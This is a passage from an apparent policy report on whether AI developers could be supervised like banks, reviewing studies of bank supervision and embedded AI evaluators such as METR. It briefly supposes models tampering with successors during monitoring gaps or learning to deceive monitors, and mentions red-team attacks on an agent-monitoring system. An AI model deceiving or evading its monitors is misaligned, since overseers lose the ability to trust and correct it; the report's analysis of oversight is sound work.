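A company that ran its models steadily but left the monitor off for nine days in a 30-day month would have monitoring coverage of 70%. That figure would be much easier to establish than the chance that a model had tampered with its successor during those nine days.

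Suppose another company reports 95% monitoring coverage. Outside inspectors choose 400 supposedly monitored hours at random, compare them with the computing records, and find that the monitor failed in eight of them, or 2%. The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so true coverage is probably between 92% and 94%. If the law required 95%, the company would have to cut its models' unattended access to its training systems until it fixed the fault.

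Coverage would not show whether the monitor detected anything important, and a company could improve the figure by classifying more work as attended. Inspectors would have to test the monitor separately and check how the company classified its work.

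## Whether close supervision makes banks safer

The second premise of the case for supervising AI developers like banks is that close supervision makes banks safer. Comparing closely and lightly supervised banks cannot test this premise, because supervisors spend most of their time on the banks that worry them most. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) studied the hours that Federal Reserve staff recorded at each bank. A bank rated 3 on the scale from 1 (best) to 5 received about 3.7 times as many hours as a bank of the same size rated 1.

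Supervisors tend to spend more time on riskier banks, which can make good supervision look harmful. Suppose that, without supervision, 12 of 100 risky banks and 2 of 100 sound banks would get into serious trouble in a year. Supervisors spend three times as long on each risky bank as on each sound one, and they halve the number of troubled banks in both groups. The risky group still has 6 troubled banks and the sound group has 1, so a researcher who compared hours with outcomes might conclude that supervision causes trouble. To avoid this mistake, researchers look for differences in supervision that are unrelated to how risky a bank is.

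### How much attention a bank gets

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses the Federal Reserve's district map to find banks of similar size that receive different amounts of supervisory attention. The 12 districts have kept their 1913 borders, and each regional Reserve Bank pays most attention to the largest banks in its own district. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion could therefore be a high priority in St Louis and a low one in New York.

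Using data from 1991 to 2014, Hirtle and her co-authors matched banks ranked near the top of their district with similar banks that ranked lower in another district. The top-ranked banks received roughly twice as many hours of supervision. Their share of bad loans was about 25% lower and their earnings were about 40% less volatile, yet they were just as profitable and grew about as fast. The gap was widest in downturns. The study estimates that 20% more hours of supervision improves a bank's safety by the same amount as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital, which is a large effect given that the smallest stress capital buffer is 2.5%.

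The two groups had similar capital ratios, so those ratios alone would not have revealed the improvement. This fits Tarullo's view that supervisors should look for risks that the rules do not capture. But the researchers could not tell how the supervisors achieved the improvement. The top-ranked banks had no more matters requiring attention than the others, and were no more likely to have a chief risk officer. They may also have had advantages that the matching did not account for, such as more loyal customers. When the researchers controlled for conditions in each district, the difference in volatility remained, but the difference in the average share of bad loans became statistically weak.

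A lapse in supervision in the 1980s allowed a harsher test. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) studies savings and loan associations, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. In September 1983 the body that supervised them in Texas, Arkansas and three neighbouring states moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly for the better air connections. Of the 48 employees in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they had to cover almost 500 institutions. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

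The institutions' behaviour changed even though the rules had not. By the end of 1985, their risky property investments had risen by about 7 percentage points more, as a share of assets, than those of similar institutions elsewhere. Savings institutions then had capital of about 3.5% of assets on average, so losing half of that extra investment would have used up a typical institution's capital. The affected institutions also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly because they made heavy use of accounting items such as goodwill, but their core capital fell by about 1% of assets.

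Kandrac and Schlusche checked whether the Texan oil boom could explain the increase in risk. Commercial banks in the same region, which had different supervisors, had no such increase. Savings institutions in Arkansas, which produced little oil, took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri. The increase stopped in early 1986, when other districts sent 250 staff for six weeks of examinations. These examiners had no personal knowledge of the institutions, which suggests that a new supervisor can do some good before its staff know each firm well.

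The researchers attribute roughly 24 additional failures to the lapse, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the deposit insurance fund. They calculated this rough figure from how strongly the same investments predicted failure in other districts. The episode was also extreme, because supervision almost vanished just after Congress had let these institutions enter unfamiliar markets. It is good evidence that almost no supervision is dangerous, but does not show whether a bank with 20 supervisors would be safer with 25.

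Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend come closer to showing whether closer supervision makes banks safer. They used data from 1998 to 2014 on about 770 banking groups with assets of at least $1 billion. Besides a bank's rank in its district, they used two other sources of variation in supervisory hours: a bank gets fewer hours when other banks in its district need more, and supervisors examine some small, sound banks only every second year. Doubling a bank's supervisory hours reduced its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. For banks already rated 4 or 5, the reduction was about 8 points.

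"Severe stress" in this study means either failure or a rating of 4 or 5. Supervisors assign those ratings, so the measure partly reflects their opinion. But the researchers found similarly large effects on failures and on very low earnings, which supervisors cannot change by rating a bank more leniently.

Supervisors can also make some banks safer while leaving others riskier. After 2008 the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about 50% and moved much of its supervisors' time to large banks. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that risk fell at large banks but rose by more at small ones. That may still have been sensible, since a large bank's failure does more damage. An AI agency that concentrated on the five to ten leading developers would face the same trade-off with smaller companies.

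These estimates do not directly predict the effect of the Federal Reserve's plan to cut its Washington supervision division by about 30%, because about 95% of the hours in the data came from staff at the regional Reserve Banks. The effect could also take years to appear, since the benefits of supervision were greatest in downturns. The last major American loosening, a 2018 law that relieved some banking groups of certain requirements, is a partial guide. *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) compared 91 groups before and after the law and found that risk and profits both rose at the large banks that benefited. But the law changed the rules, so the study cannot isolate the effect of supervision.

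### How strict the supervisors are

Two supervisors can spend the same time at a bank and reach different conclusions. State-chartered American banks can be used to test this, because state and federal examiners take turns at the same bank every 12 or 18 months. The turns follow the calendar, so banks should be in similar condition, on average, whichever side examines them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare state and federal examiners. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

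Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by upgrading them more often. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits. The increase in reported bad loans is probably a sign of better supervision, since a bank's loans are unlikely to get worse just because a stricter examiner arrives. Some banks also began to adjust their figures as the federal visit approached, so the true difference in strictness may be larger than measured.

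States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and their failed banks were more expensive to close. This evidence is weaker because states differ in many other ways. The researchers found that state examiners were more lenient mainly because they cared about the local economy and had fewer resources. They found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks. State examiners were most lenient, relative to federal ones, when local conditions were bad and strictness mattered most. An AI supervisor that answered to the state where most developers have their headquarters could face the same temptation to be lenient.

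Europe changed supervisors on a larger scale in 2014, when the ECB took over supervision of the most significant euro-area banks from national authorities. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2022) summarises a 2019 study in which Haselmann and co-authors compared banks that lent to the same company. Banks directly under the ECB reported a higher probability that the company would default, and higher risk weights. Since banks tend to understate these figures, the change was probably an improvement. But more cautious reporting does not prove that the banks became less likely to fail. The move to the ECB also changed the supervisors' nationality, location and methods at once, so it is hard to tell which of these affected the reporting.

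Stricter supervision need not reduce lending. Granja and Leuz, cited by Bonfim and her co-authors, found that small-business lending in the United States increased after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought in stricter supervisors.

### Inspections, desk reviews and distance

The cleanest evidence on inspections comes from Italy. Each year the central bank lists small mutual banks eligible for inspection, and a computer program chooses among them almost at random. The inspectors arrive unannounced. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) found that inspected banks increased the loans they classified as bad by about 3.6% within a quarter, which implies that they had been hiding losses. Their total lending fell by 2.3% and took seven quarters to recover, but they cut credit only to failing companies and lent more to sound ones.

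Directors of inspected banks were also more likely to leave the board, and the banks hired more staff for their control departments. But these are small local lenders, and the Bank of Italy's inspectors can force them to reclassify a loan.

The Portuguese inspections that Bonfim and her co-authors studied involved much bigger banks. During the euro crisis, Portugal's central bank and its international lenders had inspectors review the corporate loans of the country's eight largest banking groups. The first round, in 2012, focused on construction and property companies, and a second in 2013 covered companies in every industry. Inspectors read individual credit files and could question the borrowers. Afterwards, the banks were about a fifth less likely to extend new credit to "zombie" firms, which could not survive without it.

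In 2012 the banks changed their behaviour only towards companies in the sectors that inspectors had examined. They kept refinancing zombie companies in other industries, apparently because nobody had made them admit those losses. An AI developer might respond in the same way, fixing safeguards against biological weapons that had just failed an inspection but leaving its equally weak protection of model weights unchanged.

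Continuous attention may have broader effects. Hirtle and colleagues found that closely supervised banks also had steadier income from fees and trading, although most of the study's other results concern loans. Inspections on the Portuguese scale also take a lot of staff time. The two rounds took 58 central bank employees and 289 outside auditors a total of 153,000 hours, or about ten person-years of work per banking group.

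A cheaper method is to review many banks from the office. Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, in *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk*, an ECB working paper from 2026, compared the two methods at large euro-area banks. In 2021 and 2022 the ECB inspected 22 banks' commercial property loans on site, and reviewed 15 others in depth from a distance. The researchers then followed this ratio:

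Coverage ratio = money set aside for losses ÷ bad loans

A bank with €100 million of bad property loans that has set aside €40 million has a coverage ratio of 40%. Ratios rose after both kinds of review, but the increase lasted at least two years at the inspected banks and disappeared after two quarters at the banks with only a desk review. The researchers warn that this association does not prove cause, because the ECB chose which banks to visit according to their risk. Supervisors may also have told the inspected banks to set aside more money, which would raise the ratio without changing how the banks think about risk.

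Even if the difference is real, it may have little to do with supervisors being in the building. The inspections also went deeper and typically ended in binding demands. Evidence from Brazil suggests that supervisors can influence banks from a distance too, if they follow up on what they find. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, by Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, examines cases in which the central bank's automated data analysis prompted supervisors to act. The banks corrected inconsistencies in the risks they had reported and lent less to weak borrowers.

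Two studies that Hirtle and colleagues cite suggest that having supervisors nearby does make banks safer, since banks took more risk and earned less after a nearby supervisory office closed. But a closure may also reduce the time supervisors spend on a bank, so distance alone may not explain the results. Overall, the evidence for more attention and for checking original records is much stronger than the evidence for stationing supervisors inside a firm. An AI supervisor with a limited budget should first hire people who can read logs and run tests, and only then pay to station staff at the company.

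### How far the results carry

Studies from several countries, using different methods, find that supervision reduces ordinary banking risk or at least makes banks report it more honestly. Most have an author who worked for a central bank. That was often the only way to see the confidential data, but central banks have an interest in the results. The choice of what to measure, and at which banks, limits the studies more.

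| Study | Banks | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Hirtle and colleagues | American groups with less than $100 billion in assets | Bad loans, volatility of earnings |
| Kandrac and Schlusche | American savings institutions | Risky investments, growth, failures |
| Eisenbach and colleagues | American groups with at least $1 billion, about 80% of them under $10 billion | Failures, poor ratings, low earnings |
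| Agarwal and colleagues | American state banks with less than $10 billion | Ratings, reported bad loans |
| Passalacqua and colleagues | Italian mutual banks | Recognised losses, lending |
| Bonfim and colleagues | The eight largest Portuguese groups | Credit to failing companies |
| Jo and colleagues | Large euro-area banks | Money set aside for losses |

The American evidence is thinnest for the eight banks in the GSIB program, whose supervision is the proposed model for AI. Hirtle and her co-authors had to leave out the largest banks because no similar bank received less attention. Waiting for more data would not help much, because even 20 years without a failure would be only weak evidence that supervision worked. If close supervision cut each bank's chance of failing from 1% to 0.5% a year, the chance that all eight would survive 20 years would be 45% with close supervision and 20%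 without it.

A failure is equally hard to interpret. Closely supervised banks have failed, including three large ones in 2023, and Tarullo expects more to fail. But Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains that one failure is almost no evidence of whether the supervisors did their job, because even a prudent bank with good supervisors can have extremely bad luck.

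The case that supervision prevents catastrophes has to be indirect. One reason for optimism is that the best-supervised banks in the American study did well when conditions were bad. They were less than half as likely as their peers to rank among the worst 5% of the sample for their share of bad loans. If supervision had only fixed minor problems, it would probably have made less difference to the worst outcomes.

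Supervision may do less to prevent catastrophes, because a catastrophe may come from something nobody is examining. Bad loans are a familiar problem, and inspectors know how to find them. If AI supervisors halved the number of days on which a developer's monitoring failed, they would reduce the risks that monitoring can catch, but not necessarily the risk from a model that had learned to deceive the monitor. The second premise is therefore well supported for common failures that supervisors know how to recognise, but much less so for rare disasters. Many of the failures that worry AI researchers are rare disasters, although stolen weights and ignored test results are closer to the common failures.

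### Evidence about AI developers

Studies of whether outside evaluation makes AI developers safer would have to avoid a different bias from studies of banks. Bank supervisors focus on the riskiest banks, which makes supervision look less effective than it is. AI developers currently choose whether to let outside evaluators in, as Anthropic did with METR in October 2026. Companies that volunteer may turn out to have fewer accidents because careful companies are more likely to volunteer.

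Counting incidents would also be misleading, because evaluators with good access will find problems that would otherwise stay hidden. Italian banks' bad loans rose after inspections for the same reason. Researchers would need an outcome they could measure the same way whether or not a supervisor had been there, such as the result of a surprise test.

Comparing companies would be almost useless because there are fewer than ten leading developers. But a supervisor could randomly choose which of each company's many safeguards to inspect, as the Italian program does with banks. Suppose eight developers each have 30 safeguards, such as a filter on dangerous requests or a limit on who can copy the weights. The supervisor inspects a random half of the 240. Three months later, a separate team tests all 240 without warning and finds that 90% of the inspected safeguards work, compared with 75% of the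 others.

The difference of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 9 points, or somewhat more because safeguards at the same company tend to succeed or fail together. If companies responded to an inspection by checking all their safeguards, the experiment would understate the benefit. The Portuguese banks did not do this, but AI developers might. The supervisor would also have to keep the most important safeguards out of the lottery and inspect them all, since leaving any of them uninspected for an experiment would be reckless.

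Examiners' strictness would be easier to study in AI than in banking. State and federal examiners see the same bank a year or more apart, but even with a single developer, an AI agency could give two teams the same test results and internal documents in the same week and ask each for a separate judgement. If one team would allow a model to work unattended and the other would not, the agency would learn how much its decisions depend on who makes them.

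An outside researcher could not run either experiment today, because no outsider has equal access to all the leading companies. A government agency with legal powers could, if it prepared early. Kandrac and Schlusche could measure the effect of the move to Dallas because every savings institution had been filing the same financial reports before it happened. The later American studies were possible because Federal Reserve staff record their hours. A law on AI supervision could require developers to file standard reports for a year before the first supervisor arrives, and require supervisors to log their time from the first day.

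## Embedded evaluators and outside auditors compared with bank examiners

Bank examiners can inspect any large bank, but no outsider has comparable access to every leading AI developer. Some developers now agree to give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, working access inside the company. The best known of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit whose staff now work inside Anthropic. In 2026 it has assessed developers on at least four sets of terms, some much closer to bank supervision than others.

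### From testing models to assessing companies

Outside evaluators began by testing models. OpenAI has let independent teams test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4 in 2023. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of long unsupervised work, deception, cyberattacks and laboratory planning.

When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days to run a few tests of its own and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. A bank examiner also starts with documents the bank has prepared, but she can then ask for the underlying records, and the bank does not edit the letter reporting her findings.

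Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo, a safety lab that studies deception by AI models, points out that the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses a model. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees. It had a stake in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but Wills had made much the same point about internal models 18 months earlier.

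METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that assessed companies instead of single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about what those models could do, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast their models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote one public report after the companies decided which of their private information it could disclose. METR designed the process to run at regular intervals, regardless of model releases, and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

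The pilot is the closest AI has come to a horizontal examination, because one assessor studied the same question at four companies in the same month. But METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and comparison is the main reason bank supervisors hold such examinations. Any participant could also withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its private information, so a fifth company could have joined, disliked METR's findings and left without readers knowing.

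METR disclosed these weaknesses itself. It said that its dependence on good working relationships with developers affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. For example, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. A bank examiner also wants good relations with the bank, but she keeps her access even if the bank takes offence.

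METR's staff have also tested companies' controls directly. According to METR's *Updates*, one of them spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR published the results in March. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. This is close to what the bank examiners did when they traced the energy desk's 60 approvals back to the original messages. In each case, outsiders checked how a control worked in practice instead of reading the company's description.

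### Access like an employee's

The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October goes further. Six METR employees received company equipment, a place to work and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what the employees publish.

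Five days later, METR published a review begun under older terms that still let Anthropic veto what Jurkovic and colleagues wrote. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, even though they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Still, when a company has a veto, the public sees only the reviews it allows.

Having evaluators work on Anthropic's equipment helps protect the company's secrets, which matters because attackers target evaluators too. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a company that provides the laptops may be able to see which files the evaluators open. Bank examiners would not want a bank to know which loan file interested them. An agreement with evaluators could forbid the company from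 checking which files they open.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and with the consulting firm Accenture, and it has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have narrower rights to publish. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

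METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research best shows what this kind of work involves. It lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny, METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw staff surveys and performance data for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems. About nine of the eleven weeks fell before the October announcement, so the study is only partial evidence of how the new access works.

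METR's study took two and a half people eleven weeks, which is 27.5 person-weeks, or about half a person-year. The New York Fed used to have about 21 people supervising a typical large firm all year, roughly 40 times as much labor. But METR was studying one question, so a single bank examination is a fairer comparison. A dozen examiners working for six weeks would work 72 person-weeks, which makes METR's study comparable to a small examination. A team of six permanent evaluators would be half the size of the New York Fed's average team, not counting the Fed's risk specialists.

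OpenAI followed in mid-November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

Using four assessors brings in more kinds of expertise, and OpenAI would still have three if one left. The risk is that an issue falls outside every assessor's scope. If one group studies deception, another the monitoring of agents and a third the models' internals, perhaps nobody will check who can copy the weights. At a bank, the lead of the dedicated team is responsible for noticing such a gap. OpenAI would need someone in the same role, preferably not one of its own employees.

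### Eight differences from a bank examiner

The table compares METR's team at Anthropic with a federal bank examiner.

| Question | Bank examiner | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor? | A public agency | Anthropic chose METR |
| Who pays? | The agency, largely from compulsory fees on banks | METR's donors; Anthropic provides free use of its models |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Congress | Either side |
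| Can the assessor compel information? | Yes, by law | No |
| What does the assessment cover? | The whole bank | Safety questions, within the access Anthropic gives |
| Can the assessor order changes? | The agency can | No |
| Must the assessor report what it finds? | Yes, to the agency | No law requires it, but METR publishes its results |
| What is the penalty for misleading the assessor? | Fines or prison | None specific to METR's work |

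METR is the most financially independent of these organizations because it takes no money from AI companies. The OCC relies on fees from the banks it supervises, and the Federal Reserve charges large banking groups for their supervision. These fees do little harm because a bank cannot withhold them from an examiner it dislikes. An ordinary financial auditor is more exposed to pressure because its client pays it and can hire another firm.

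Other evaluators may find that harder. Apollo Research, for example, offers a monitoring product called Watcher. If a developer it was assessing also became a large customer for Watcher, Apollo would be in much the same position as Arthur Andersen, which sold consulting services to Enron while auditing its accounts.

The differences in legal power matter most when a company has something to hide. Federal examiners can question a national bank's officers under oath, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. An Anthropic employee who lied to METR might lose her job, and she or the company might face legal trouble if the lie reached investors or regulators. But no law specifically requires her to answer METR's questions, or to answer them truthfully.

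If METR's team discovered that a developer had left its monitoring off for nine days, the team could ask why, urge the developer to fix the fault and publish what it found. Many companies would fix it immediately to avoid embarrassment. If the developer refused, METR could do nothing more, whereas a bank supervisor could issue a finding and then seek an order. The developer could also end the arrangement before the team discovered anything else. A bank can change supervisors by changing its charter, but it cannot operate without a supervisor.

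Even without a new law, developers could make the arrangement harder to end. When a company listed on an American stock exchange dismisses its financial auditor, it must announce the dismissal within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor over its accounts. An agreement with an evaluator could copy both rules. The developer could still remove an evaluator who had found something alarming, but it would have to do so publicly, which the pilot's terms would not have required.

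The duty to report matters even when the company cooperates. An examiner who sees something dangerous tells her agency, which has the power to act. METR's six staff can tell their managers, and METR can publish a warning, but revealing a weakness in a developer's security before the company has fixed it might help thieves. Evaluators therefore need a public authority they can warn in confidence.

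### Whether METR is independent enough

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. The essay appeared soon after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and a month before Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Its main objections are that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

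METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a research centre, Constellation, that hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. That would be inexpensive and would give outsiders more evidence than METR's own assurances. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Readers can then treat its findings with care, but disclosure does not make an evaluator more willing to accuse a friend.

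One part of the financial objection is that $10 million of METR's funding came, through a programme at the research organisation RAND, from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. SE Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

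METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction, but that rule does not cover a company's investors. METR has many other supporters, including several foundations and the British government's AI Security Institute. It raised commitments of about $71 million between February and August 2026, so it could probably survive losing a $10 million grant. The connection to Anthropic's investors is worth disclosing but would give them little leverage over METR.

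The other part concerns tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. METR accepts many of them for free, and SE Gyges argues that they are worth millions of dollars and therefore amount to payment. Whether they do depends on how METR uses them. Free tokens for testing Anthropic's models are part of the access, just as bank examiners can read a bank's files without being charged. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, which looks more like a gift. METR could buy those tokens with its donors' money.

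Staffing is a more serious problem. SE Gyges puts METR's total staff at about 35, against thousands at Anthropic, and suggests that perhaps only a handful work on evaluations. That guess looks too low, because METR lists 27 technical staff, though they do not all evaluate companies. Even so, putting six people in each of five developers would take 30, more than METR's whole technical staff. Hiring them would be harder than funding them. If each evaluator cost $500,000 a year, $71 million would pay for about 140 years of work, but METR would have to compete with AI companies for the people.

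SE Gyges exaggerates what bank examiners do by writing that they send bankers to prison, which only a court can do. But examiners do have legal backing, which METR lacks. The objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority is therefore correct, and hiring more staff or moving out of Constellation would not answer it.

The essay's most serious accusation is that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade real oversight. This is less convincing, since Amodei also wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. A voluntary scheme could still delay a law by making one seem unnecessary, even if nobody intended it to.

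METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than its social circle or its funding. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's risk reports in May, October and November, which a merely friendly evaluator probably would not have done.

However, METR accepted each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, so nobody yet knows whether it would call a model too dangerous to use if Anthropic disagreed and billions of dollars depended on the answer. Bank supervisors face similar pressure, and some have given in to it, but those who resist do not lose their access to the bank.

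### What METR and Anthropic say the work is for

METR claims less for its work than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. It wrote that its pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability", and called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public. Years earlier, after its first work on GPT-4 and Claude, it had asked people not to regard either model as audited. METR says its mission is to discover and publish evidence about what AI systems can do, what risks they bring and how well safeguards work.

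METR's work gives readers some assurance, because people who understand the technology have seen private evidence, formed their own view of it and put their names to a conclusion. Readers still cannot be sure that METR saw everything important or that the company will act on the findings.

Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what outside evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. It wants evaluators to be experts in assessing frontier models and in how such assessments go wrong. It also wants them to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

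METR meets the test of financial independence reasonably well. Operational independence is harder, because METR needs Anthropic's permission to study the company's unreleased models. Any private evaluator would need such permission, however careful it is about donations. Anthropic has good reasons to invite evaluators in, since their reports give the public more information than the company could safely publish by itself. But those reasons do not justify expecting an evaluator to do a supervisor's job, which includes acting when the company will not.

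### Auditors and public authorities

Governments have also begun to ask for outside checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Anthropic describes its pledge as working with outside "auditors or evaluators". Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have no agreed standard to audit against for the first month.

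Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes further in one respect by requiring large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. A developer will not be able to end the audits if it dislikes the results. It may still be able to choose a lenient auditor, so the rigor of the audits will depend largely on who qualifies as an auditor and what auditors have to check.

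New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The register is a first step toward a list of AI laboratories, though it would omit those with little revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

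| Arrangement | What it supplies of an examiner's work | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Expert judgement based on inside information | Legal powers, and protection from dismissal |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and outside audits that a supervisor could build on | Legal force |
| Illinois audits | A regular check that developers cannot refuse | Continuous presence; auditors do not normally order changes |
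| New York's office | A public authority that receives incident reports and can seek penalties | A dedicated team inside each developer |

These arrangements would be more useful if they were connected. New York's office will have legal authority but no staff stationed inside developers. METR has people inside Anthropic but can't compel it to act. It would help if METR could give the office, in confidence, its full evidence of any serious fault that Anthropic refused to fix. A law would have to allow this, because an evaluator's agreement with a company may forbid the evaluator to share the company's secrets.

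Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, British financial regulators can require a bank to accept an outside expert's investigation of a question the regulator chooses. The bank pays, but the regulator must approve the expert and receives the report. An AI agency with this power could send METR or Apollo into any developer, including one that had never invited an evaluator. The developer could no longer end the work, and the agency could issue an order based on the evaluators' findings.

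## Regulatory capture and the supply of expert staff

An agency with all the powers of a bank supervisor could still go easy on the companies it oversees. The fourth premise of the case for supervising AI developers is that governments can contain this danger, known as regulatory capture, along with supervision's other drawbacks. Capture is closely tied to staffing because the people best able to judge a frontier developer's work are often those the developer would most like to hire.

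### Jobs, money and a shared outlook

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, distinguishes capture through material interest from what he calls cultural capture. In material capture, an official may hope for a better-paid job at a firm she oversees, her agency may depend on such firms for its budget, or firms may support legislators who then put pressure on the agency.

Cultural capture can happen without any reward. Officials come to see problems as the industry does because they identify with its people, look up to them or know them socially. Kwak describes how staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial company in 2010. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the agency that regularly supervised the company.

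Kwak draws partly on laboratory experiments. In one, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. These experiments do not prove that status influences bank examiners, and Kwak accepts that in most real cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome.

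Dedicated teams are especially vulnerable to both kinds of capture. They meet the same managers for years, rely on them for information and want a tolerable working relationship. Wide discretion also makes leniency easy. A supervisor who lets a matter drop breaks no rule, and few outsiders will hear of it.

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where officials resemble the people they oversee, mix with them socially and believe in the industry's purpose, and where the industry has high status and the issues are technically difficult. All of this is true of frontier AI. Someone who joins an AI agency to prevent a catastrophe may have studied with a developer's safety researchers and think of them as colleagues working on the same problem. She may find it harder to distrust the safety team, whose test results she has to check, than the sales department.

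### Capture, honest agreement and lack of skill

If a supervisor accepts a developer's written test for biological weapons risk when a trial with trained biologists would reveal more, her letter to the company may not show why. She may want a job there, or admire the scientists who designed the test. She may have studied the evidence and honestly concluded that the test was good enough. Or she may not know enough biology to see what it misses.

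The remedies differ, however. Limits on later employment help if she wants a job, rotation helps if she has grown too close to the scientists, and training helps if she lacks the knowledge. An honest judgement needs no remedy, even if it turns out to be wrong. Regulators loosened many bank rules before the 2008 crisis, but Kwak warns that the crisis alone does not prove capture, because many officials had plausible reasons to think looser rules would benefit the public.

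An agency could check for capture by asking supervisors who have never worked on a company to review its file with the name removed. If they reached the same conclusion as the original supervisors, closeness to the company would be unlikely to explain it, although the whole agency might share the industry's outlook. The agency could also check whether supervisors' mistakes mostly favour the company, since mistakes due only to lack of skill should sometimes favour it and sometimes hurt it. But a supervisor who does not understand a test may accept the company's explanation, so lack of skill can also produce mistakes that mostly favour the company.

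### What auditors found at the OCC

In *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well the OCC protected its large-bank supervision from capture. GAO interviewed 69 supervisory employees, read documents from three examinations, and analysed 3,622 decisions to keep staff away from banks they had financial or personal ties to. It looked for weaknesses that could let capture go unnoticed, and did not try to establish whether banks had captured anyone.

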